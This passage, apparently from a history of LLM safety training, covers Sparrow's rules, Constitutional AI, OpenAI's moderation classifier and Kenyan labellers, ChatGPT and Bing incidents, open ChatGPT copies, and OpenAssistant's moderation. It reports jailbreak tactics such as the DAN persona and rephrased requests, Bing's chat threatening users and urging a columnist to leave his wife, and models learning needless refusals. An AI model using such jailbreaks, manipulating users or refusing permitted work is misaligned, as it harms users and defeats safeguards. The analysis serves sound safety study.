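In this formula, p is the draft's preference score, a is the average preference score, and each f is the estimated probability that the draft follows one of the n rules. A draft with an average preference score that follows every rule gets 0.5. A second draft might have a preference score one point above average but almost certainly break one rule, with f = 0.01, while following the rest. If the formula covers all 23 rules, the second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, so this draft gets 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60 and beats the first. Averaging over many rules reduces the effect of a single serious breach, so an operator who cares most about threats would do better to reject any draft that fails the rule against them.

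When people tried to make Sparrow break one of 18 tested rules, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, a large improvement on the models it was compared with. Because these participants were attacking it, the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see a breach. It also excludes Sparrow's five other rules.

The average also hides the fact that training did not help with the rules most relevant to toxic output, those against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions (small slights against members of a group). It also did not help with the rules against medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons. Sparrow could find web pages, including forum posts, that supported a stereotype. Many of the people who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them. To protect participants' well-being, the team had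 also limited the data it collected on the most unpleasant rules and let people skip them without losing pay, which left less data for training the rule model on abuse.

### Written principles instead of harm labels

Anthropic's next approach used no human labels for harm. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) starts with an assistant trained only on human judgments of helpfulness. The researchers gave it harmful requests and had it criticise each reply against a written principle, such as avoiding harmful or toxic content, and then rewrite the reply. They trained the model further on the rewritten replies.

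For the RLHF stage, a model compared two replies to a harmful request and chose the one that better satisfied a principle. These choices replaced those of crowdworkers in the red-teaming data. People still compared replies for helpfulness, and they also wrote the principles.

Written principles have practical advantages. To change the policy on crude jokes, for example, a developer can edit a sentence and have the model relabel everything overnight, whereas Anthropic's earlier method would have needed tens of thousands of new human choices. Outsiders can read the principles and object to them. Developers can also use a principle to train the model to explain its objections instead of just refusing, which addresses the gap Bai and colleagues had found in their red-teaming data.

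The weak point is the judging model. If it labels dialect as abuse, as the toxicity classifiers did, the error will recur across the whole dataset, and nobody will have read the individual cases. A short list of principles also leaves much to interpretation. Crowdworkers disagreed about what "harmful" meant, and labels from a single model hide that disagreement because they record only one interpretation.

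### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI also built a separate classifier to catch what training missed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes a system that covers sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Unlike Perspective's list, this one includes self-harm and omits profanity. A message about self-harm may contain nothing abusive, and its writer may need help, so an operator may not want to treat it like a threat.

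Abuse is a small share of what people write, which makes examples expensive to find. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hateful. If people label 10,000 messages at random, they will find about ten hateful ones. Now suppose a rough first classifier scores a million messages, of which 1,000 are hateful, and people label the 10,000 with the highest scores. Even if the classifier puts only half of the hateful messages in that group, the labellers will find 500. Developers can train a better classifier on these labels and repeat the process. This is a simple form of active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. (Another is to choose the messages about which the model is least certain.)

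OpenAI used active learning to find such rare cases. But if the first classifier gives low scores to threats in a particular dialect, labellers never see those threats, and the next version will miss them too. Labelling some random messages as well reduces this risk.

Markov and colleagues claimed that the approach produces classifiers that outperform off-the-shelf models and that it also works for other definitions of unwanted content. These are a developer's claims about its own product, so an operator would still need to test the classifier on its own users' messages, especially if the operator defines harassment differently from OpenAI.

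### The people who labelled the abuse

Systems of this kind depend on people whose job is to read abusive text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published in January 2023, described some of them. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had helped build a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and had helped remove toxic text from training data.

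About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of them and reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of company documents. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child.

Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

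| | Workers and documents | Sama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker would have had about two minutes for each, or nearly eight minutes at Sama's figure of 70. Some passages were longer than 1,000 words. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said this also had to cover its premises, equipment, benefits, quality checkers and managers.

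OpenAI responded that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and could opt out of any work without penalty. Even if OpenAI believed this, the four workers' accounts suggest that a promise in a contract is not enough to protect people doing this work.

Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early, and the companies give different accounts of why. That month Sama had begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate project, and some of the 1,400 images it delivered carried OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Sama said it stopped after OpenAI added instructions that referred to illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the ones in question. Four Sama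 employees said managers told them the reason was a TIME article from the same month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The workers no longer had to handle the abusive material, but most moved to lower-paid work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's replies had a very different experience. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, and most enjoyed the work. But they worked mostly on ordinary requests. Unpaid volunteers labelled OpenAssistant's data in 2023.

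Labelling abuse is also difficult. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story still counted as sexual violence if the victim later seemed to respond willingly. The document that TIME saw contains no answer.

### A million users in a week

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had mostly tested its assistants on a fairly narrow group of users. For most of the InstructGPT project, it admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone with an account in the countries OpenAI served. It had more than a million users within a week and about 100 million monthly users after two months.

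At that scale, even rare failures happen often. If a million people each sent ten messages and one reply in 10,000 were abusive, there would be about 1,000 abusive replies. The users were also more varied than any team of paid red-teamers. Many weren't trying to provoke bad replies, but others treated getting past the assistant's refusals as a puzzle and shared their solutions online.

ChatGPT declined many direct requests for offensive text, but one user got it to write a rap claiming that women and scientists of colour were inferior to white men. Another popular trick was to tell it to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", that answered everything. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that assigning ChatGPT a persona could also make its ordinary replies up to six times more toxic than they were by default.

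Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, added a chat assistant built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Only selected testers could use it at first, but within days they were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

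Nobody had taught Bing's chat to do this the way Twitter users had taught Tay. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to reply in a tone the company had not intended. Research at the time used much shorter conversations. Anthropic's typically included about four choices between replies, and the practice dialogues that Sparrow generated in training stopped at 12 messages. Training on short conversations may explain the problem, but this is only a guess because Microsoft has not published how it trained Bing's chat.

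On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The limit kept most conversations too short for the trouble to start, but it also cut off people whose further questions were harmless.

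## Open copies of ChatGPT and their safety measures, spring 2023

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, to academic researchers. The weights soon leaked over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, so anyone could download a strong base model, although Meta's licence still ruled out commercial use. According to *Hello Dolly* (2023), an announcement by the software company Databricks, Meta had spent over 80,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training each model. Within weeks several groups had turned LLaMA into an assistant for a few hundred dollars or less, mostly by training it on replies generated by OpenAI's models.

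Running the smallest LLaMA required little equipment. Its seven billion parameters take up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Simon Willison recorded someone running it on 11 March on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with four gigabytes of memory. It needed ten seconds per token, so a 100-token reply would have taken about 17 minutes. Three days later it ran on an old phone at one token per second.

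### Stanford's Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, announced the first well-known copy of ChatGPT on 13 March. They took 175 instructions and replies that people had written for an earlier project and used them as examples to have text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, write more instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 instructions with replies for less than $500. Instruction tuning the smallest LLaMA model on this data took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Those 24 GPU-hours were less than a three-thousandth of what Meta had used to train the base model.

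Five of the researchers then compared the two models' replies without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test instructions came from the same earlier project as the 175 examples, so they probably resembled Alpaca's training data more than real users' questions would.

Taori and colleagues listed toxicity and stereotypes among Alpaca's known problems. Their public demonstration filtered content with OpenAI's moderation classifier. It also watermarked the text with a statistical pattern in word choice that lets others detect, with some probability, that Alpaca wrote it. The team later took the demonstration down because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", adding that it had mostly served its purpose of presenting their research. The training data and code stayed public, so others could still build a version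 without the filter.

Taori and colleagues had already acknowledged that people could get around both safeguards by training their own model. They argued that publishing the data and code added little risk once they had described such a simple recipe, and that other researchers could not study the model's faults without them. They allowed only academic use because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and they had not designed adequate safety measures.

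### Five more assistants

Vicuna and Koala, two more LLaMA assistants, followed within weeks. LMSYS (*Vicuna*, 2023), a group of researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities, trained its model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (*Koala*, 2023), also at Berkeley, trained theirs on a mix of ShareGPT conversations, Alpaca's examples and several public datasets.

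Nomic AI trained GPT4All on replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) groups it with Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala as an attempt to broadly imitate a proprietary model. GPT4All therefore raised the same question about OpenAI's terms, and its training data could also pass on OpenAI's style of refusal.

Dolly 2.0 and OpenChatKit avoided LLaMA's and OpenAI's restrictions on commercial use. Both were built on base models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models openly.

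| Assistant | Source of replies | Licence | Safety training | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT, through ShareGPT | Non-commercial | Some inappropriate conversations removed; not enough to ensure safety, according to LMSYS | OpenAI's classifier, on users' messages in the demonstration |
| Koala | ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and public datasets | Academic research only | Adversarial prompts from ShareGPT and Anthropic's comparisons | OpenAI's classifier, in the demonstration |
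| Dolly 2.0 | Databricks employees | Commercial use allowed | Replies free of obscenity, as far as Databricks knew | Left to the operator |
| OpenChatKit | Public datasets and machine-generated text | Commercial use allowed | Some safety dialogues among 43 million examples | Its own moderation model, supplied with the assistant |

Anyone who downloaded Vicuna or Koala got the assistant without the filter used in its demonstration. Even in the demonstration, Vicuna's filter checked only what users wrote, so it could not stop an abusive reply to a harmless message. Gehman and colleagues had measured this failure in base models.

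Koala had the most deliberate safety training of the LLaMA copies. It used about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons between replies. Geng and colleagues labelled the replies in words instead of training a reward model. During training, preferred replies followed a marker such as "a helpful answer" and rejected ones followed "an unhelpful answer". In use, the prompt always contained the positive marker, so the model could learn from bad replies without learning to give them by default. An operator who left out the marker would presumably lose some of the benefit. The whole training run took six hours and cost less than $100.

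It is unclear how much this helped, because Geng and colleagues reported no toxicity measurements with the release. In their test of general quality, crowdworkers slightly preferred a version trained only on ChatGPT's replies and a set of human answers, without Anthropic's comparisons or the other public datasets, though the difference may have been due to chance.

### OpenChatKit's moderation model

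The company Together released OpenChatKit on 10 March with a filter that operators could download and run themselves. Together created the training data with LAION, the volunteer organisation behind OpenAssistant, and the company Ontocord.

OpenChatKit's filter is a language model with six billion parameters. Its prompt contains the possible labels, some labelled examples and a new message, and the model continues the text with a label. Together's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023) lists five labels: "casual", "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution", "needs caution" and "needs intervention". The assistant answers the message unless the label is "needs intervention".

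Together's model page, *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, gives examples of messages and their labels. "I hate my job and I don't want to go there" is labelled "possibly needs caution". A joke about sitting in the wrong section of the "Stormfront bus", named after a white supremacist website, is labelled "needs caution", so the assistant would still reply to it. A message claiming that certain people are doing terrible things and that "we should do something" about them is labelled "needs intervention", though it contains no insult or swearword.

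Together announced the model as a check on the user's message, but on the model's page it says the model checks the assistant's reply as well. An operator who followed only the announcement would leave the assistant's replies unchecked, as Vicuna's demonstration did.

In *The OIG Dataset*, Nguyen, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted operators to choose their own settings because what is acceptable varies between countries and age groups. One service might allow sexual content but block attempts to extract personal information, and another might offer parental controls. The team planned labels for categories such as hate and sexual content. Together's first model could not support such choices because its five labels indicate only how serious a message is. It learned from the first version of the moderation data, which had about 66,000 examples according to LAION's *Open Instruction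 Generalist*. The second version had 134,000.

The assistant itself was also trained on some safety examples, taken from conversations in which people had tried to provoke Anthropic's models. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the examples rated 0 to 2 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 4, so some moderately harmful replies may have remained.

### How a copy learns to refuse

Vicuna's developers did little safety training, but they trained the model on ChatGPT's replies, which reflected OpenAI's safety training. Suppose a conversation posted to ShareGPT included a request for shoplifting tips, which ChatGPT declined. Instruction tuning makes the model more likely to produce the replies in its training examples. If the model at first gives that refusal a 1% probability, its loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. Raising the probability to 90% reduces the loss to 0.1. After enough such examples, the model will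 also decline similar requests that were not in its training data.

A copy of ChatGPT is trained only on the finished replies, not on the drafts that OpenAI's contractors ranked lower or the instructions they worked from. It learns needless refusals as readily as sensible ones. What it learns about refusing also depends on which conversations the developer keeps, and from May 2023 the makers of uncensored models deleted the refusals before training.

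Gudibande and colleagues measured how training on ChatGPT's replies affects a model's toxicity. They collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations and 37,000 other ChatGPT replies, then trained a version of GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this data. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts and scored the toxicity of the output with Perspective. The copies were significantly less toxic than their base models, and toxicity fell further as the amount of ChatGPT data grew. The researchers attributed this to the copies learning to abstain as ChatGPT does.

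A model can lower its average toxicity score by declining to continue an opening, even a harmless one, and most openings in that collection are harmless. The result shows that a copy can inherit restraint, but not how often that restraint is misplaced. Nor does it show how the copies would respond to a polite request for help with a crime, or to a user who kept pushing.

### Style without knowledge

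The copies closely matched ChatGPT's style. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated 57% of the base LLaMA's outputs as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% for both ChatGPT and the copy trained on the most data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, this copy also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model.

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on ChatGPT conversations made LLaMA worse:

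| Training added to LLaMA | Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | Correct answers, 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Narrow imitation closed a good part of the gap, but the broad imitation behind Vicuna and Koala did not help on any of the study's benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is that a base model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and a small amount of further training mostly changes how it presents that knowledge. Refusing is easy to copy for a similar reason, since it takes much less skill than being helpful, as Bai and colleagues had found.

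Confident prose also misled the crowdworkers who judged it, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern. This casts doubt on the best-known claim of that spring, that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

Most of the Koala team worked on this study. In April they had suggested that carefully chosen data might let small models match large closed ones, but in May they concluded that open projects would gain more from better base models than from further imitating closed models.

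### What became of the copies

In August 2023, LMSYS released Vicuna 1.5, which used a better base model, Meta's Llama 2. By then the group had opened Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. LMSYS published a million real conversations in September. Researchers used messages from Vicuna's users to build ToxicChat, a test for safety classifiers.

Koala's developers published its weights as a difference from LLaMA's, which users had to add to the original weights. The download page, BAIR's *Koala*, limits them to academic research. Stanford later released Alpaca's weights in the same form, according to dasarpai's *Stanford Alpaca*, which reproduces the project's description. This kept each release formally within Meta's licence, but the leak had made the original weights easy to get.

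Development of the rest soon slowed or stopped. Alpaca's code was last changed in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects. A November 2024 copy of the change history on the model page for Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b* shows no changes after June 2023. OpenChatKit's moderation model was still available in 2026, with 1,095 downloads in a month.

### Why projects wanted replies written by people

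Databricks had a commercial reason to want training data without licence restrictions. Its first Dolly, released on 24 March 2023, used an old EleutherAI model and Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Willison (2023) thought it was a shame that the company had reused data with licence restrictions, and expected someone to produce a free replacement soon. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that customers' most common question was "can I use this commercially?"

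Databricks therefore had its own staff write the data. As Willison reported, 5,000 employees helped produce 15,000 requests and replies, which the company published under a licence that lets anyone reuse and change them. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ghodsi described the work as showing the model "how to behave".

Writing new replies also frees a project from another company's judgments about what to refuse and how to word refusals. Gudibande and colleagues point out that a copy inherits its teacher's weaknesses and biases, and that its developers cannot directly improve on the teacher's data collection. But human writers have their own norms. Databricks warned that its dataset probably reflected the interests and word choices of its employees, who are not representative of the world's population. Employees writing for their company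 are also unlikely to supply many examples of how to answer an abusive stranger.

ShareGPT conversations were also poorly suited to preference training, because they normally have only one reply to each message and reward models are trained on comparisons between replies. Koala's team had to use comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose crowdworkers had judged other models' replies. People around LAION disagreed about whether an open assistant needed such comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that a good assistant could be built without RLHF by training it first on a huge dataset of average quality and then on a small, good one. OpenAssistant's team, which overlapped with theirs, set out to collect both replies and rankings from volunteers.

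## How OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote, labelled and moderated its data, 2023

OpenAssistant started in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to The Decoder, its founders were Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann. Kilcher had released GPT-4chan in June 2022, and Nguyen also worked on the moderation data behind OpenChatKit. LAION's early web page for recruits, *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, describes the group as communities around two Discord chat servers, LAION's and Kilcher's. Newcomers could take any unassigned task from a public list, and more than 200 people eventually contributed code.

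LAION is a German association that publishes open datasets for AI, including the image collections that made the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. Hahn's *OpenAssistant* describes LAION as the association behind the project, with Köpf and Kilcher as the driving force. The project's main paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), credits LAION with giving legal advice and acting as the website's formal contact. Redmond AI, Stability AI and Hugging Face provided computing power.

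The project released its data and models on 15 April. *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (Kilcher, 2023) lists over 600,000 human-generated data points. Most of these were probably ratings rather than messages, since volunteers wrote 152,867 messages and gave 461,292 ratings, about 614,000 in total.

### From opening prompt to finished tree

OpenAssistant stored each conversation as a tree. The opening prompt is the root, each reply branches off the message it answers, and any path from the root is a conversation in which user and assistant take turns. Volunteers wrote both parts, one message at a time, so the project could use a message even if its author wrote no others. But the assistant's part in a single conversation could come from several people with different ideas of how an assistant should behave.

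Suppose a volunteer submits the complaint about the printer, insult included. This was probably acceptable, because the team had asked for prompts with different degrees of politeness. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the team used a lottery to choose which ones could grow into conversation trees. If the lottery picks this one, three volunteers review it, and it needs an acceptance score of 0.6 to continue. If the score is the share of reviewers who accept the prompt, at least two of the three must accept it. If the prompt fails, its tree ends there and stays out of the dataset.

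If the complaint passes, two volunteers each write a reply as the assistant. Every reply also needs three reviews and a score of 0.6. Somebody then answers each reply as the user, with a message such as "I already tried that", and two more people respond to each follow-up. The tree then has 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, which is the team's target. Volunteers rank the competing replies at each point, and the team requires three rankings.

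The website also automatically deleted any reply with more than four red flags, so five volunteers acting together could delete a reply they disliked. If the flags were on the opening prompt, it abandoned the whole tree. It halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to a message in it. These settings come from the first version of *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), and the team had used different ones earlier in the project.

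By the release, over 13,500 volunteers had helped produce 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees and 35 languages. Models had written 8,576 of the messages. Only 10,968 trees were complete, with an average of 8.4 messages each. Another 52,159 trees, more than three-quarters of the total, were single prompts still waiting in the lottery, with no replies. For training, OpenAssistant (2023) offered a version without spam or deleted messages, which has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. The data is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

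OpenAssistant lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together about 71% of the total, but only 66 in Greek and 19 in Slovak. Köpf and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to publicity from prominent people in machine learning, and they thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting the website. Three reviews probably offer less protection in languages with so few messages, because the same few people have to write and check them.

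### What the labels covered

Reviewers first decided whether a message was spam. They then answered yes-or-no questions about whether it broke the guidelines and rated it on several five-point scales.

| Label | Type | Meaning in the guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language mismatch | Yes or no | Wrong language for this part of the dataset |
| Not appropriate | Yes or no | A user's prompt without a clear request |
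| Personal information | Yes or no | Non-public details that could identify someone |
| Hate speech | Yes or no | "prejudice towards a group classified as protected" by the law of Germany, the UK, the USA or the volunteer's country |
| Sexual content | Yes or no | Contains or requests sexually explicit content |
| Quality | Scale | Follows the guidelines, above all by being accurate and helpful |
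| Creativity | Scale | Unusual question or original approach |
| Humour | Scale | Sarcasm, wordplay or other jokes |
| Rudeness | Scale | Dismissive, rude or insulting to the other side |
| Violence | Scale | Describes explicit violence, or glorifies, encourages or plays it down |
| Helpfulness | Scale | No separate definition |

This definition of hate speech is much narrower than toxicity. Calling the assistant a useless idiot is rude, but it doesn't attack a protected group. The definition also depends on where the volunteer lives, so two volunteers can both apply it correctly and disagree. Probably few volunteers knew the relevant law in detail, even for their own country.

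None of the labels was meant for polite help with a crime. Volunteers could give a well-written list of shoplifting tips a low quality rating for breaking the guidelines, but they would also give a low rating to a reply with factual mistakes. A developer who wants to remove harmful advice from the data can't find it by filtering on one label. Similarly, the violence scale combines describing violence with encouraging it, so a history lesson about a massacre and a call for one could both get high scores.

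The label "Not appropriate" is confusing too. Köpf and colleagues treat it as one of three human toxicity labels, along with hate speech and sexual content, but the guidelines define it only as the lack of a clear request. A volunteer who followed that definition would apply it to the one-word prompt "printer", while one who went by the name would apply it to a crude joke.

Many messages in the released files have two values called "toxicity". One comes from Detoxify, and the other appears to be the volunteers' rudeness rating. For a harmless request about labour economics, Detoxify's value is 0.0004 and the volunteers' is 0.17. An average of 0.17 can result from two reviewers choosing the lowest of the five steps and one choosing the middle, so it is not a sign of abuse.

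Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, volunteers were asked for the full set of labels on every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only the mandatory labels on about nine in ten of the user's follow-ups. This makes the data less useful for studying how users become abusive during a conversation.

### Warnings before refusals

Volunteers writing as the assistant had to stay polite and respectful even if the user was not. The right answer to the printer complaint is therefore advice about the printer, without an insult in return. The rule gave OpenAssistant deliberate examples of calm replies to rude users.

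For risky subjects, Köpf and colleagues drew on informed consent, the idea that people should understand a risk before they decide to take it. Volunteers were to warn the user and give useful feedback rather than refuse whole categories of request. If someone asks whether mixing bleach and vinegar makes a stronger cleaner, for example, a good reply would explain that the mixture releases chlorine gas and suggest a safer way to clean.

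Replies about medicine, law or chemistry had to explain that a language model can be wrong and that the user should consult a professional before acting. Volunteers could decline requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. They were not to encourage violence, or to give information that could be used for self-harm if they had good reason to suspect that someone intended to use it that way. Otherwise they were supposed to answer the question.

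The ranking rules supported this approach. Volunteers had to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings and replies that buried the information under unnecessary detail. If rankers followed both rules, a brief warning followed by an answer would rank above a lecture. This could have reduced the exaggerated caution that Bai and colleagues had seen in Anthropic's early assistants.

The rules for prompts excluded many of the most difficult cases. LAION told volunteers not to write requests that "leave the assistant with no other choice but to refuse", and not to try to jailbreak the assistant, which means getting it to abandon its original purpose. Such a ban makes sense because thousands of similar refusals would add little and might make the assistant refuse too often. It also reduces the amount of disturbing text that volunteers have to read. Reading such text was a serious problem for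 the workers in Kenya who labelled abuse for OpenAI.

Under LAION's rules, the dataset should not contain a plain request for help with shoplifting, although a public assistant will receive such requests. It should therefore also lack a polite refusal of that request and a ranking that places the refusal above a list of tips. A reward model trained on the rankings would have few examples that compare a safe reply with a dangerous one. OpenAI's data for InstructGPT probably had the same gap.

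The ban also makes it harder for a model to learn where the limits are. The data can include a good answer to "How do shops catch shoplifters?", but the model also needs examples of how the assistant should respond when the user wants to avoid getting caught. The data probably also has few conversations in which a user rephrases a refused request, invents an excuse, or asks the assistant to play a character without rules. People were already using these tactics on ChatGPT while the volunteers were writing.

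Some volunteers ignored the ban. For a test in April, Kilcher and colleagues took 22 prompts from the lottery, including "How do I build a bomb?" The dataset probably contains other requests like it, but the team did not collect them systematically.

The team also tried to keep out text from ChatGPT, which would have brought in OpenAI's style of refusal. It banned people it caught pasting in ChatGPT's replies and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", which must have caught many copied refusals. But the guidelines required volunteers to remind users on risky subjects that the assistant was a language model, so the search could also catch people who were following them. LAION suggested detectors such as ZeroGPT to people labelling replies, but warned that these tools can mistake human text for AI text and the reverse.

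### Merging conflicting rankings

Volunteers often ranked the same replies differently, so the team merged their rankings with ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method first counts how many people prefer each reply to each of the others. It then goes through the winning comparisons from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The accepted comparisons give the final order.

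Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies to the printer complaint. Reply A suggests restarting the router, B asks for the printer's model, and C jokes before suggesting a restart. Four volunteers rank them A-B-C, three B-C-A, and two C-A-B.

| Comparison | Votes | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B over C | 7–2 | Accept |
| A over B | 6–3 | Accept |
| C over A | 5–4 | Skip, because A is above B and B is above C |

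The final order is A, B, C. The three majorities form a cycle, so any order must contradict at least one of them, and this order contradicts only the narrowest.

Merging the rankings loses some information. The team trained its reward models on pairs taken from the merged order, so the training data would rank A above C, although five of the nine volunteers preferred C. The data would also not show whether a win was narrow or unanimous.

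The method mattered less at the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, which allowed at most two replies to a message. Two replies cannot form a circle, so merging the rankings is a simple majority vote. Trees from earlier in the project could have more replies, but if only three people ranked them, Tideman's method could not settle a circle, because every majority in it would be 2–1. If all three people preferred A to B, at least one of them would also have to prefer B to C and C to A, which is impossible in a single ranking. With the majorities equal, the order depends on how the program breaks ties.

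### Points, the Trollboard and human moderators

OpenAssistant couldn't pay its volunteers, so it gave them points and published daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Volunteers earned more for replying as the assistant than for writing a prompt. They earned many of their points later, when others ranked a reply highly and agreed it was not spam, and they could lose points for negative reactions.

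This rewards careful work, but also replies that other volunteers like. If most rankers prefer daring answers to cautious ones, a volunteer who keeps adding warnings may earn less. The guidelines told volunteers to set aside their own beliefs when ranking, but that is hard to enforce.

Moderators had another leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they received. A moderator could look at everything a suspicious user had written instead of waiting for a report about each message. Moderators could delete one message or all of a user's messages at once. The website kept the deleted text but did not export it for training.

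Köpf and colleagues considered the Trollboard effective because there were far more users than moderators, but they gave no figures on how much abuse it caught. Negative reactions can also come from people who dislike an opinion, so it makes sense that a moderator had to review the person's messages first. Moderation remained a burden, and Willison mentions in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the overhead of running moderation teams was among the reasons Kilcher gave for closing the project in October 2023.

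### What Detoxify found in the deleted messages

To check the moderation, Köpf and colleagues ran Detoxify on messages from finished trees in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that stayed in the dataset. The table gives Detoxify's average scores as percentages.

| Category | Deleted | Retained | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
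| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

Köpf and colleagues conclude that moderation was effective because the deleted messages scored higher in every category. The comparison shows that reviewers and moderators removed toxic messages more often than others, but not that they removed most of them, because there were about 21 retained messages for every deleted one. If the toxicity scores were accurate probabilities, about 158 of the deleted messages and about 705 of the retained ones would be toxic. The scores are probably not that accurate, especially for text in which abuse is rare, so these counts are not good estimates. But the averages are compatible with a good deal of toxic text remaining in the dataset.

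Even the deleted messages had a low average score, 0.046. At most 9.25% of them, or 316 messages, can have scored 0.5 or higher, because a larger share would make the average higher even if all the rest scored zero. A filter that removed every message scoring at least 0.5 would therefore have missed more than 90% of what the project deleted.

Many of those messages were not toxic. Volunteers and moderators also removed messages for poor grammar or factual errors, and when they deleted a message, they had to delete every reply below it. An automatic toxicity score does not identify these cases, so Köpf and colleagues concluded that such scores alone are not enough to decide what belongs in the dataset. To measure how much abuse Detoxify missed, they would have needed to compare only the messages that people had deleted for being abusive.

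A second test compared Detoxify's six scores with the volunteers' three toxicity labels on 115,153 messages. Each human label correlated with at least one automatic score, and vice versa. In April, Kilcher and colleagues described this as strong agreement. The later conference version dropped "strong", which seems right, because one correlation per label is an easy standard to meet and the meaning of "not appropriate" was unclear.

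In the April version of the paper, the team described its effort to provide a dataset "free of unethical or harmful responses" but warned that unsafe content might remain. In the conference version, the team kept the warning but not that description, and recommended using models trained on the data only for academic research.

### Whose judgement it was

The volunteers came from many countries but may not have been very diverse in other ways. Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of the 270 respondents to a survey were men and that the median age was 26. They had reported the same two figures in April, when there were only 226 respondents: 201 men, 10 women, 5 who were non-binary or other, and 10 who preferred not to answer. The team may not have updated the figures as more answers came in, but the imbalance is too large for this to matter much.

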